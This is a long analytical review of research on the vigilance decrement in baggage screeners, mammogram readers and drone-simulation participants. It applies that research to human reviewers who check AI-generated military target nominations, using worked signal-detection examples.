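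This was a fast successive task, the only kind in which Parasuraman and Davies expected sensitivity to fall. But the margin of error includes a loss of 0.06 in d′ per block, which would total about 0.7 if it continued for an hour. The experiment is good evidence that the criterion shifted but weaker evidence that sensitivity did not fall.

A recorded decision on every item also doesn't guarantee that the reviewer paid attention to each one, because they can click "approve" without looking.

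### Do people run out of mental resources?

Theories of why people get worse during a watch have different implications for a faster stream. According to resource-depletion theory, sustained attention uses up a limited supply of mental capacity faster than the person can replace it. If so, a faster stream should drain the supply sooner, and sensitivity should fall more steeply over time. This is the rate-by-time interaction that researchers have had trouble finding. Rest should restore performance, but encouragement should not refill the supply.

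People find vigilance tasks tiring. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) measured workload and stress in a traditional task and in one that other researchers had designed to encourage mindless responding. They concluded that the decrement comes from the limits of effortful attention, not from mindlessness. Fraulini and colleagues cite evidence that blood flow in the brain slows during a watch, and slows more in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones. Depletion theory would predict this, but blood flow might also slow because people are trying less hard.

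The theory's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how to measure the supply. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls it the most popular account of the effect but says it offers "at best a qualitative and vague model". This is a serious problem for target review, because the theory gives no clear way to decide how demanding the job is. A reviewer who studies each nomination for 45 seconds sees only 1.3 a minute but works without a pause. That job is easy if the number of events drains the supply, but it may be harder than a fast laboratory task with gaps between the items if the drain depends on minutes of effort.

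### Does attention drift away?

In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed an alternative, resource-control theory, in which capacity stays constant but people gradually lose control over where it goes. The mind tends to wander by default, and keeping it on a dull task takes effort. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a related theory in which people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing against the other things they could be doing or thinking about.

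*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* offers some support for this. People did a ten-minute online task and sometimes reported whether their thoughts were elsewhere. A′ declined as mind wandering increased. But a shift in criterion can also lower A′, and people who notice themselves doing badly may give up and start daydreaming. Hemmerich and colleagues write that researchers have not tested resource-control theory extensively, and that its explanation of why control weakens is still rather abstract.

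Control theories don't clearly predict how pace affects attention. A faster stream might keep reviewers engaged by leaving less idle time, or its repetitiveness might make them lose interest sooner. It could also cause more misses even if reviewers spent no more time daydreaming. If a nomination stays on the screen for 20 seconds, a reviewer who daydreams for the first ten can still examine it. If a new one appears every two seconds, the same daydream covers five nominations.

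### Do people learn to expect fewer signals?

In his 1955 expectancy theory, James Deese proposed that observers use what they have seen so far to estimate how likely the next signal is. Craig developed this into an explanation of the decrement in 1978, suggesting that people start by reporting too many signals, then report fewer until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. Klein and Feltmate say that his analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this adjustment as a major cause of the stricter criterion.

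The early-shift reviewer, for example, rejects 17 nominations out of 100 (8 invalid and 9 valid), although only 10 are invalid. If they reduced their rejections to 10 with no change in d′, they would reject between three and four valid nominations instead of nine, but they would approve between three and four invalid ones instead of two. The number of invalid nominations approved would nearly double without any fatigue or loss of ability.

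According to this theory, a faster stream with the same share of invalid nominations should not change the reviewer's final criterion. The reviewer might reach that criterion sooner, because they see more nominations each hour. Detections would then fall more steeply at first in the fast stream, but d′ would not. If the extra nominations were nearly all valid, the final criterion would also be stricter.

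The theory explains shifts in the criterion better than it explains lapses. It also assumes that people have a fair idea of how many signals there are, though they often get no feedback. Fraulini and colleagues note that Craig himself saw this kind of adjustment as an unfortunate result of poor training, and they don't think it is typical of vigilance tasks. But unrealistic training could easily cause the same problem in a targeting cell.

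### Is it capacity or effort?

The 2026 feedback experiments are a useful test of whether depletion or drifting control explains the loss. In Robison, Flores and Rudd's *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, a gray character flashed for 40 milliseconds about once a second, and students pressed a key if it was a zero. One sixth of the characters were zeros. The task paused for ten seconds after every 90 characters. During the pause, some students saw an accuracy score, while the others saw only a countdown.

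Since both groups rested for the same time, under depletion theory the score could raise performance overall but could not slow the decline. If anything, students who tried harder should have used up their capacity sooner. Under control theories, feedback could do both, because it can draw attention back to the task.

In the first experiment, with 595 students over nine minutes, d′ fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Part of this difference came from an early improvement in the feedback group. When Robison and colleagues left out the first block, the effect of feedback on the decline was less than half as large but still significant. The decline was also smaller with feedback in the second experiment, which lasted 18 minutes.

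These results suggest that much of the decline was avoidable. At least some of the loss in these students was probably one of effort or control, because a number on a screen should not have restored capacity that had run out.

The third experiment complicates this conclusion. Robison and colleagues tested 281 students at a more selective university, and feedback affected neither how well they performed nor how much their performance declined. These students scored higher on reasoning tests and did better on the task. In the combined data from the first and third experiments, feedback helped people with low reasoning scores most and those with high scores hardly at all. Perhaps the stronger students were already keeping track of their own performance. But their d′ still fell, with or without feedback. If this was not because of a drop in effort that feedback could correct, something else must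 have caused it, possibly depletion.

The comparison of students was also unplanned, prompted by the failed replication, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. Even the longer sessions lasted only 18 minutes, so capacity may still run low after an hour or two.

It is also unclear what feedback preserved. The criterion became stricter over time, and feedback also reduced that shift in the first two experiments. Robison and colleagues could not measure lapses of attention, because the zeros were all equally hard to see. Feedback may have prevented daydreaming without changing how well people saw the characters they attended to.

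The change in hits and false alarms in the second experiment does suggest a real loss of sensitivity. Averaged over both groups, hits fell by about 15 percentage points from the first block to the last, while false alarms rose by about 4 points. A stricter criterion would have lowered both, as would lapses in which people failed to press the key. Lapses could explain the rise in false alarms only if people sometimes pressed the key without looking, which is a possible but less natural explanation.

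### What each loss would look like in approvals

The next table compares the early-shift reviewer with three versions of the same reviewer later in the shift. Each later version approves 4 of the 10 invalid nominations. The last row covers 100 additional hypothetical nominations with glaring errors, which produce an impression four standard deviations above that of the average valid nomination.

| | Early | Lower sensitivity | Stricter criterion | Lapses on a quarter of items |
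|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid nominations approved (of 10) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Valid nominations rejected (of 90) | 9 | 18 | about 3 | about 7 |
| Total approved (of 100) | 83 | 76 | about 91 | about 87 |
| Glaring errors approved (of 100) | fewer than 1 | about 11 | about 2 | about 25 |

In this example, a reviewer who loses sensitivity approves fewer nominations, because they start to reject valid ones by mistake. A reviewer whose attention lapses, or who adopts a stricter criterion for rejecting, approves more. If the quality of the nominations hasn't changed, a rising approval rate is therefore a reason to suspect lapses or a stricter criterion.

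Obvious errors make it easier to tell the two apart. The reviewer with a stricter criterion approves more of the doubtful cases but still catches nearly all the obvious errors, whereas the reviewer who lapses approves a quarter of the obvious errors without looking at them. Sending this second reviewer clearer pictures would make little sense, although they might well help someone who had lost sensitivity.

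The changes can also occur together, as they did in McCarley and Yamani's experiment. If a reviewer lost sensitivity and adopted a stricter criterion for rejecting nominations, the two effects on the approval rate might cancel out, but both would increase the number of invalid nominations approved.

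## What happens when professional screeners face a faster stream?

Most participants in the event-rate experiments were new to the task and had little at stake. Airport baggage screeners are trained staff, and their work has a lot in common with reviewing nominations. They check an X-ray image of each bag for prohibited items, which are the signals in this task, and within seconds either pass the bag or reject it for a further search. The images are complex, and most bags are harmless.

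The image also stays on the screen while the screener decides. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, point out that the signals in See and colleagues' meta-analysis lasted at most 1.5 seconds, so anyone who looked away could miss one entirely. A screener whose attention drifts briefly can look again, and so can a reviewer with a nomination on the screen. The main difference between the jobs is that a screener usually searches each bag from scratch, while a reviewer checks a recommendation.

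### Planted threats

Real bombs and guns are so rare that an airport can't use them to measure how well its screeners perform. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-rays of about 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. Screeners who reject one of these bags learn at once that the threat was fictional, and those who pass one learn that they missed it. The share of planted threats that screeners catch is their hit rate.

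*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screeners' hit rate on planted threats reflects how well they detect real ones. It compared about 1.2 million planted threats at one European airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who caught more planted threats were also more likely to catch the real items. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the planted ones, perhaps because some planted images look artificial. The planted hit rate therefore overestimates the share of real threats that screeners catch, but it is useful for comparing people or conditions.

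Ranking screeners with even moderate reliability takes about 100 planted threats per screener, and a screener may see only about three in 20 minutes. That is too few for a supervisor to spot one person's decline in one session, so researchers have to pool thousands of sessions.

Planting threats also changes the job by making signals more common and giving screeners feedback, both of which improved performance in some of the laboratory studies. The performance of a reviewer who gets neither might decline more than a screener's. A targeting cell could copy the method by adding known invalid nominations to the stream, provided it had a reliable way to block any strike on them. If it also added known valid nominations, it could measure false alarms.

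### The 20-minute limit

European rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images for 20 minutes at a time before they must take a ten-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint. According to Buser's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance research and not from studies of baggage screening, but the only evidence for this is a conversation with an airport security expert. When Speed and colleagues wrote, American screeners worked 30 minutes at a time, and the origin of that limit was also unclear.

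Airports have a reason to want longer sessions. Some now send X-ray images to a quiet room away from the checkpoint, and screeners lose time walking there and back every 20 minutes. Several of the studies below come from one Swiss research group that wanted to know whether the 20-minute limit is necessary.

### Hit rates at quiet and busy times

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) reported the first large field result in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*. They analyzed planted-threat records from an airport where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. Time into the session had no overall effect on the hit rate. The rate held steady when screeners worked more slowly, but when they judged more than the median of 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30.

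In the busy sessions, screeners missed 6 percent of planted threats at first, 8 percent after 20 minutes and 13 percent after 30. Most of the increase came in the last ten minutes, beyond the European limit. CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for security research, reports that the decline in detection was already measurable after ten minutes.

A rate of 5.4 images a minute, or one every 11 seconds, is less than a quarter of the usual laboratory threshold of 24 events a minute and not far above the 3 a minute implied by the Lavender source. With complex images, a stream well below the laboratory threshold can apparently be fast enough to affect screeners' performance.

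*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) then tested longer sessions at an international airport over four months. The researchers randomly divided screeners into two groups and analyzed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. One group could screen for up to 60 minutes, and the other screened for about 20. Both worked in a remote room and had up to 20 seconds for each bag. Together they judged 436,512 images.

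In the group with longer sessions, the effect of time in the session again depended on load, the number of images judged per minute. The table shows the hit rates that the published coefficients imply for a typical screener at midday. "Early" and "late" are one standard deviation before and after the average time in the session, and low and high load are one standard deviation below and above the average load.

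| Load | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

Only the decline at high load is clearly larger than chance would explain. The three rows start at similar levels and then diverge. This rate-by-time interaction did not appear in most of the laboratory experiments.

Screeners in this group also decided faster and rejected fewer bags as a session went on, whatever the load. On average they judged roughly seven images a minute and spent just under four seconds on each. They were therefore deciding for less than half of the session, so they were not simply short of time.

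The longer sessions did little harm overall, partly because only 15 percent of images came at high load. The average hit rate was 85.5 percent in the group with long sessions and 85.7 percent in the other. Differences between screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as load, time, date and time of day combined. Buser and colleagues suggest that an airport might gain more by attending to these differences than by controlling load.

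The study may understate the decline, because screeners could stop when they felt tired. They chose to end 129 of 1,170 sessions early, so the results from late in a session came disproportionately from screeners who felt able to continue. On average, screeners said afterwards that the work became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the ideal session length would be 32 minutes.

The largest data set shows a much smaller version of the same interaction. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 642,035 images with planted threats, which 1,482 screeners had judged over two years at a European airport. The same people worked both at the noisy checkpoint and in a remote room. Their hit rate fell over a session in both places, and fell more at high load. The coefficients imply a loss of about 0.8 percentage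 points from early to late in a session at high load, and 0.4 at low load.

Moving to the quiet room raised the hit rate by 1.1 points, more than either of those losses, but it did not slow the decline. Almost all the sessions ended within about 20 minutes, before most of the drop that Meuter and Lacherez found, so the two results may be compatible. The decline within the European limit seems to be real but tiny, and the evidence for a larger one comes from busy sessions that exceed that limit.

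### Was load the cause?

All of these researchers compared busy periods with quiet ones instead of assigning screeners to a fast or slow stream. Busy periods differ in more than speed. There may be a queue of impatient passengers, or a flight full of families with cluttered bags. Buser and colleagues adjusted for the date and the time of day, which would remove some but not all of these differences.

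The measure of load is also a problem because it counts the images a screener actually judged per minute, which depends partly on the screener's own speed. A screener who hurried through a session out of boredom would appear in the data as working under high load. Part of the apparent effect of load on misses could therefore come from hurrying, which can cause misses even if performance does not decline over a shift.

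The airport records also cannot show whether sensitivity fell. Screeners rightly reject many bags for ordinary violations, such as a large bottle of water, and the records don't distinguish these from harmless bags rejected by mistake. The false-alarm rate is therefore unknown, and d′ cannot be computed without it.

The field study's coefficients imply that, at high load, rejections fell from 11.4 to 10.3 percent of bags and the hit rate fell from 87 to 81 percent. If every rejection were a false alarm, d′ would have fallen by about 0.17. If false alarms instead made up only 2.5 percent of bags at first and accounted for the whole drop in rejections, d′ would not have fallen, and the screeners would only have become more reluctant to reject bags. The records are consistent with either account.

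### An hour without a break

A simulation can provide the missing data on false alarms. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 71 professional screeners judge X-ray images for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Each screener did the task twice, once with threats in one in eight bags and once with threats in half the bags.

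Performance did not decline over the hour in either group, and the breaks made no difference to it. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. Screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress, which might matter over months. Mackworth's participants had recovered fully after a half-hour rest, but these screeners had no decline for a break to reverse.

The criterion did move. When threats were rare, false alarms fell after the first 20 minutes, and when half the bags contained threats, they rose. The experimenters had told the screeners how common threats would be, but the screeners still needed some experience of the stream before they adjusted fully. This is what Deese's expectancy theory predicts, and it suggests that telling reviewers the software's error rate may not be enough to set their criterion.

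The trial has limits as evidence about a faster stream. It did not compare different event rates, and even in the condition with fewer threats, they were far more common than at an airport. The screeners also knew that nothing would happen if they missed one.

It did expose a problem with d′. By that measure, the screeners seemed better at telling threats from harmless items when threats were rarer, even though they were also spending less time on each image. Buser argues that this is implausible, and that the equal-spread assumption behind d′ is at fault. Bags with threats vary more in how suspicious they look than harmless bags do. An alternative measure, called d with a subscript a, allows for this:

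dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of impressions from harmless bags divided by the spread from bags with threats. When s is 1, the formula gives d′. The trial produced an estimate of 0.65 for s.

Invalid nominations probably vary a lot too, since they might include a decoy, a friendly tank or a school. In the first worked example, false alarms fell in the late shift and d′ held steady. If s were 0.65 for that reviewer, dₐ would fall from about 1.99 to 1.75, so the same decisions would count as a loss of sensitivity of about 12 percent. Anyone who measures a targeting cell will have to check which assumption about s fits before deciding what has gone wrong.

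### Saving effort by speeding up

In most vigilance tasks, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly over time. In inspection tasks such as baggage screening, they also detect fewer signals over time, but they respond faster. Rubinstein (2020), in *Divergent response-time patterns in vigilance decrement tasks*, ran three experiments to explain the difference. The main cause was whether people had to respond only to signals, as in most vigilance tasks, or to every item, as inspectors do. The difference did not depend on whether people had to search an image or whether a computer set the pace.

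Under Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation resource theory, people gradually withdraw effort from a task that gives them little in return. An inspector can do this by looking at each item for less time and then giving the usual answer, that nothing is wrong. The theory resembles Jerison and Pickett's idea that careful looking comes to seem not worth the effort, but it also accounts for the change in speed.

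The airport results fit this account better than simple depletion of mental resources. Depletion could explain why hits fall more at high load, but it does not obviously explain why screeners speed up or reject fewer bags. Boredom is a worse explanation. If too little stimulation were the cause, hits should have fallen most in quiet periods, but they held steady then.

In the study of two work environments, screeners became faster as sessions went on when they missed a planted threat, but their speed when they caught one hardly changed. A screener can reject a bag as soon as they see a threat, but to pass a bag they have to decide they have looked long enough. If they were giving up the search sooner, their misses would get faster while the time taken for most hits stayed the same. Latscha and colleagues consider Rubinstein's theory a plausible explanation, though they say more research is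 needed to explain why the change was mainly in the misses.

However, the theory is loose enough to fit many results, and nobody measured effort or payoff at these airports. Depletion could also be part of the cause if people cut their searches short because searching has become harder. The practical prediction is clearer than the mechanism. A targeting reviewer's usual answer is to approve, so one who saved effort by cutting searches short would approve more nominations and spend less time on each, which would look like improvement on a commander's dashboard.

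### Two hundred mammograms in a row

Breast screening provides outcome data that the airport records lack, because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. Its pace is also closer to the one reported for Maven. In English screening, a specialist spends a median of 36 seconds and a mean of 69 seconds on each woman's mammograms, compared with 45 seconds per target for the Maven officer. The specialists set their own pace, so these studies test the effect of a long session at a slow rate, not of a faster stream.

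The first study, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), was a randomized trial. Two specialists read each batch of mammograms, normally in the same order, so if both become less alert towards the end, they are more likely to miss the same cancers. In the trial, the second reader worked through half of the batches in the opposite order, so that at least one reader would be fresh for each woman. Among 1,194,147 women, the two readers together detected cancer in 0.88 percent with opposite orders and 0.87 percent with the same order, which was not a significant difference.

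That is good evidence against a large decline within a typical batch, but the median batch included only 35 women. In 30 of the 46 centers, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which would make the two decisions less independent.

However, readers often went through several batches without stopping. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's records to follow readers through up to 200 women after a break. They analyzed 360 readers' decisions on 1,069,566 women. The table shows how the average time and the recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) changed over a session.

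| Women read since the last break | Recall rate | Seconds per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 |

Most of the drop in recalls came from fewer false positives, and cancer detection did not change significantly. Measured d′ held steady while the criterion became stricter, so these readers, like the airport screeners, became faster and less willing to raise an alarm.

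Easier cases later in a batch are unlikely to explain the change, because recalls fell for both readers as they worked, even where they went through the batch in opposite orders. The pattern also appeared in sessions of every length, so it didn't come from mixing quick readers who worked longer with slow readers who stopped early.

"No significant change" does not rule out some loss of detection. The best estimate was that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2 percent with every five women, which compounds to about 4 percent after 100 women and 8 percent after 200. The margin of error at 200 women runs from about a 21 percent drop to a 3 percent rise.

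This makes the English result more consistent with a Norwegian one that seems to contradict it. In records for 610,104 women in Norway, detected cancers fell by 5 percent and false positives by 19 percent over the first 100 cases. In England, recalls fell by 21 percent over the same number of cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries may have become stricter, but that this led to more missed cancers in Norway because Norwegian readers started from a different criterion. English readers may have been recalling many women with only minimal signs of disease, and could stop doing so without missing many cancers.

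Breaks partly reversed the shift. Readers initially recalled about 5 percent of women after at least eight hours away, and about 4.7 percent after a break of 20 minutes or more. A rest might similarly restore some of a targeting reviewer's willingness to reject nominations, even if the reviewer's ability to tell good nominations from bad ones had never changed.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues call the change over a session an improvement and recommend letting readers continue through 200 women if they wish. That seems reasonable for breast screening. Suppose a reader catches 80 percent of cancers at the start of the day, and the reader's false-positive rate falls from 4.7 to 3.5 percent, as it did on average. If d′ stays the same, the reader will then catch 76 percent. Among 10,000 women, about 100 of them with cancer, that means about 120 fewer false alarms and 4 more missed cancers. A targeting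 reviewer who shifted by the same amount, with equally rare errors to find, would approve about 120 more valid targets and 4 more invalid ones.

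## What has been found in simulated drone and weapon-release tasks?

The experiment closest to a real decision about whether to attack is the two-hour simulation described earlier, in which 131 students managed four drones and checked the output of software that marked tanks as enemy. It used a single slow event rate, so it can show how reviewers change over time but not whether a faster stream makes them change more. Other simulations of drones and ground robots did vary the rate. A faster stream made people worse in some, made no difference in others, and made them better in the rest.

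### Two hours of authorizing strikes

Each student received 60 tank images in two hours, or one every two minutes, the pace the Maven officer reported for working without Maven. The students also counted green diamonds on 60 other images, clicked on unidentified aircraft, and answered questions in a chat window. All the tasks together came to about two a minute. The researchers kept the load low to study the fatigue that comes from having too little to do.

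An earlier review had found that automation tends to be worse than none when it is right less than about 70 percent of the time. One of the two groups had software below that threshold, at 60 percent, and the other had software above it, at 86.7 percent.

In most vigilance experiments, performance declines most in the first 20 to 30 minutes. In this experiment, the students with the poorer software maintained their accuracy on the tanks for about 45 minutes, did worse for the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The table compares accuracy in each period with accuracy in the first 15 minutes, as a standardized effect size. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

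| Task and software | 15–30 min | 30–45 | 45–60 | 60–75 | 75–90 | 90–105 | 105–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, 60% correct | −0.29 | +0.05 | −0.62 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.99 | +0.17 |
| Tanks, 86.7% correct | −0.79 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.47 | −1.02 | −0.37 | +0.12 |
| Diamonds, 60% correct | −0.95 | −0.28 | −1.05 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.39 | +0.11 |
| Diamonds, 86.7% correct | −0.49 | +0.37 | −0.81 | −0.07 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |

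In the second hour, the decline was mostly on the tanks, which were harder to tell apart than the diamonds and circles. The researchers suggest that even this light workload slowly used up the students' mental resources, leaving too little for the harder task after about an hour.

The recovery at the end doesn't fit that explanation very well. With the poorer software, accuracy rose from its lowest point to slightly above its starting level in 15 minutes, without a rest. The students could see on a map that the drones were nearing the ends of their routes, and the researchers think this prompted a final burst of effort. If so, the students could still do the task, and much of the earlier decline was probably a loss of effort. The researchers allow for this too, noting that after 45 minutes the students also let more images expire unopened, which suggests that their motivation had dropped.

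### Was it really a decline?

The zigzags in the table are a reason for caution. Accuracy on the diamonds dropped in both groups between 15 and 30 minutes, recovered, and dropped again between 45 and 60. Accuracy on the tanks dropped by almost the same amount in both groups between 75 and 90 minutes. Fatigue would not normally come and go like this. The images appeared as the drones passed fixed locations, so the students probably all saw mostly the same images in about the same order, and some periods may have contained harder ones. Testing more students would not average this out, because the harder images would be harder for all of them.

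The software's reliability also varied a little from one period to the next. Each period contained only seven to nine tank images, so one extra wrong recommendation would lower the software's accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points, and anyone relying on it would also do worse. The long run of poor results with the 60 percent software still looks like a real decline, but its exact timing is less certain.

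The researchers did not report d′, and one to three wrong recommendations per period are too few to follow a student's hit rate over time. So the experiment can't directly show whether the students lost sensitivity, changed their criterion, or stopped looking.

### Did tired students lean on the software?

The researchers also recorded how often students confirmed the software's recommendation. They expected this to rise, since agreeing saves a tired person effort. In driving simulators, tired drivers had been more likely than rested ones to switch on optional automation, even though it didn't improve their performance.

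On the tank images, by contrast, agreement with the software fell over the two hours in both groups, and it fell further with the poorer software. The students agreed too often at the beginning and too rarely by the end, compared with how often the software was right. The researchers suggest that the students came to see checking the software's recommendations as an extra job, and so began to ignore them.

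Accuracy and agreement together can reveal more than either does alone. Let A be the share of correct decisions, G the share of recommendations that the person confirms, and r the share that are right. If the signal is a wrong recommendation and the person answers every item, then

H = ½ [1 + (A − G) ÷ (1 − r)]

F = 1 − (A + G + r − 1) ÷ 2r

Suppose the software is right 60 percent of the time, and a reviewer's accuracy falls from 75 to 65 percent while their agreement with the software falls from 65 to 55 percent. The reviewer still catches 62.5 percent of the software's mistakes (the hit rate), so all of the new errors are rejections of correct recommendations. The share of correct recommendations rejected (the false-alarm rate) doubles from 17 to 33 percent, and d′ falls from 1.29 to 0.75. If accuracy fell by the same amount but agreement stayed at 65 percent, the reviewer would also catch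 fewer of the software's mistakes.

A fall in both measures could mean that tired students were overruling good advice. That would differ from the pattern in airport screeners and mammogram readers, who raised fewer alarms as they worked. But the two measures did not follow each other closely in this experiment, so overruling can't explain all of the decline in accuracy.

It is also unclear whether overruling the software would have led to more or fewer strikes on the tanks. The software sometimes recommended "Do Not Authorize", and a student who rejected that advice was authorizing a strike. Falling agreement therefore doesn't show that the students became more reluctant to attack. In the simplest version of target review, every recommendation is to strike, so a reviewer who disagrees is always choosing not to.

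### The same nominations with more going on around them

Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, used the same simulator to study overload. For one hour, 101 students judged tanks and counted diamonds with software that was right 80 percent of the time. The image tasks came equally often for everyone, but the quieter groups had 102 side tasks in the hour and the busier groups had 820. The side tasks included responding to radio calls, comparing pairs of digits, and reading a chat window.

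Accuracy on the two image tasks averaged 80.9 percent in the quieter groups and 77.1 percent in the busier ones. The busier groups left an average of about 12 tank images unopened, compared with about 6 in the quieter groups. The number of nominations per minute was the same in all groups, so measuring it would not have revealed this problem. A reviewer who also answers messages and keeps a log handles more events per minute than the nominations alone.

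The students' overall accuracy on the tanks was 75.7 percent, lower than the software's. A student who confirmed every recommendation in time would have scored about 80 percent, above the students' average, but would have caught none of the software's mistakes.

The busier groups also agreed with the software less often on the tanks, 70.5 percent of the time compared with 75.4 percent. Lin, Matthews and colleagues had expected overloaded people to save effort by agreeing more, according to the journal version of the study, *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (2020). Conscientious students were especially likely to overrule the software when they were busy, apparently because they preferred to take charge.

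However, some of this drop in agreement may come from the scoring. Half of the students worked under management by consent, in which nothing happened until they answered. When an image timed out for these students, Lin scored it as incorrect and as not agreeing with the software. Leaving images unopened therefore lowered both scores, even if students treated the images they opened the same way as before. If the two-hour experiment scored expired images like this, the rise in unopened images after 45 minutes would also account for part of its decline in accuracy and agreement.

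The other half of the students worked under management by exception, in which the software's choice took effect unless they objected in time. They left an average of 7.1 images unopened on each image task, compared with 5.1 under consent. An unopened nomination leads to no strike under consent, but under exception it leads to whatever the software recommended. In an older simulation, one operator supervised four highly autonomous drones attacking a list of targets. Management by exception gave the best results on several measures, but drones also destroyed friendly targets more often.

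### Street video and map symbols

Two experiments with a simulated ground robot varied event rate directly. In the first, *Establishing Workload Manipulations Utilizing a Simulated Environment* (Abich, Reinerman-Jones and Taylor, 2013), 56 volunteers watched video from a robot driving itself through a Middle Eastern town. They had to click on any enemy soldiers or armed insurgents it passed, but not on friendly soldiers or civilians. In a separate task, they watched about 24 symbols on a map and reported when any appeared, disappeared or moved. The table shows the percentage of threats or changes they detected.

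| Task | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats in street video | 58% (15 people a minute) | 68% (30) | 81% (60) |
| Changes on the map | 61% (6 changes a minute) | 59% (12) | 39% (24) |

Participants did better on the video task but worse on the map task when the stream was faster. Both tasks also felt more demanding, so the participants' sense of effort would not have shown which one they were doing worse on.

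Every event on the map was a change that participants had to report, so a higher event rate also meant more signals. Participants missed about 5 changes when there were 12 a minute and about 15 when there were 24. At the fastest rate, they had an average of 2.5 seconds to notice each change, identify its type, and click the right button.

More surprisingly, participants watching the video detected a larger share of threats in the faster streams. About 2 in 15 people were threats at all three rates, so threats arrived more often in the faster streams, which might have kept participants more alert. Two further conditions allow comparisons at the same threat rate. With 2 threats a minute, participants detected 58 percent when they saw 15 people a minute and 68 percent when they saw 30. With 8 threats a minute, they detected 79 percent at 30 people a minute and 81 percent at 60. More frequent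 threats could explain most of the improvement from 30 to 60 people a minute, but not the improvement from 15 to 30.

Abich and colleagues reported only the share of threats that participants detected, so the higher scores could reflect a greater readiness to call people threats instead of a better ability to tell threats from non-threats. A reviewer with that readiness would approve more invalid nominations. A logging error also left usable video results for only 29 participants.

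In the second experiment, reported in *Impact Of Three Task Demand Factors On Simulated Unmanned System Intelligence, Surveillance*, Abich, Reinerman-Jones and Matthews (2017) again found that a higher event rate improved threat detection and worsened change detection. Doing both tasks at once made people worse at each and raised their distress. Abich and colleagues conclude that the usual workload models apply better to abstract symbols than to realistic human figures. A higher event rate also made people feel more engaged in both tasks, so greater engagement can't by itself explain why only one of them improved.

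### When too little happens

Operators on long drone missions often have too little to do. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2014 investigation of more than 400 American military drone accidents and mishaps, which found that inattention was one of the main contributors. These were failures in flying the aircraft rather than in reviewing targets, but much of the job is the same sort of monitoring.

Lin describes active fatigue, which comes from making continual adjustments, and passive fatigue, which comes from watching a system that needs almost no input. In a driving simulator, passive fatigue slowed people's braking and steering in an emergency, while active fatigue had little effect. The students in the two-hour tank simulation seemed to have passive fatigue. They felt far less engaged afterwards but no more distressed, and they rated their workload at only 32 out of 100 with the better software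 and 40 with the poorer.

Kelley and colleagues tested whether a slow stream could be worse than a fast one. Twenty-two soldiers each completed a four-hour simulated mission on each of two days. They watched symbols on a map, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy appeared. They saw 4 events a minute for two hours and 19 a minute for the other two, with a 15-minute break in between. Half started with the slow stream and half with the fast one.

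On the first day, accuracy in the slow stream was about 92 percent for the first 15 minutes, 88 percent for the next 15, and roughly 80 percent after that. In the fast stream, it averaged about 91 percent and did not decline significantly. The steeper decline in the slow stream would be a rate-by-time interaction in the unexpected direction, with a negative k in the earlier equation.

The statistics don't establish this. The analysis that included both rates was not significant, perhaps because the sample was small. Kelley and colleagues then analyzed the two rates separately and found a significant decline only in the slow stream. But a significant result in one condition and a nonsignificant result in the other do not show that the conditions differ. On the second day, accuracy fell in the fast stream as well.

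Kelley and colleagues write that the soldiers responded more quickly in the fast stream, but the average response times they print are 1.05 seconds for the slow stream and 1.45 seconds for the fast one. If these averages are right, the soldiers may have stayed accurate in the fast stream by taking longer over each event.

Even on the first day, the slow stream produced fewer mistakes in total. A soldier who saw 60 events in 15 minutes at 80 percent accuracy would get 12 wrong, while one who saw 285 at 91 percent accuracy would get about 26 wrong. A commander who sped up a slow stream to keep reviewers alert could improve their accuracy and still end up with twice as many errors.

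Kelley and colleagues also tried two ways of keeping the soldiers alert on the second day. One group had the extra task of keeping a drone's camera pointed at a target, and another had short sessions of bright blue-green light. Delays during the pandemic left only five people in two of the three groups, so the results were inconclusive. The researchers suggest switching people between tasks at set intervals, which seems sensible given how early accuracy fell, but they did not test it.

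### Blood flow at two event rates

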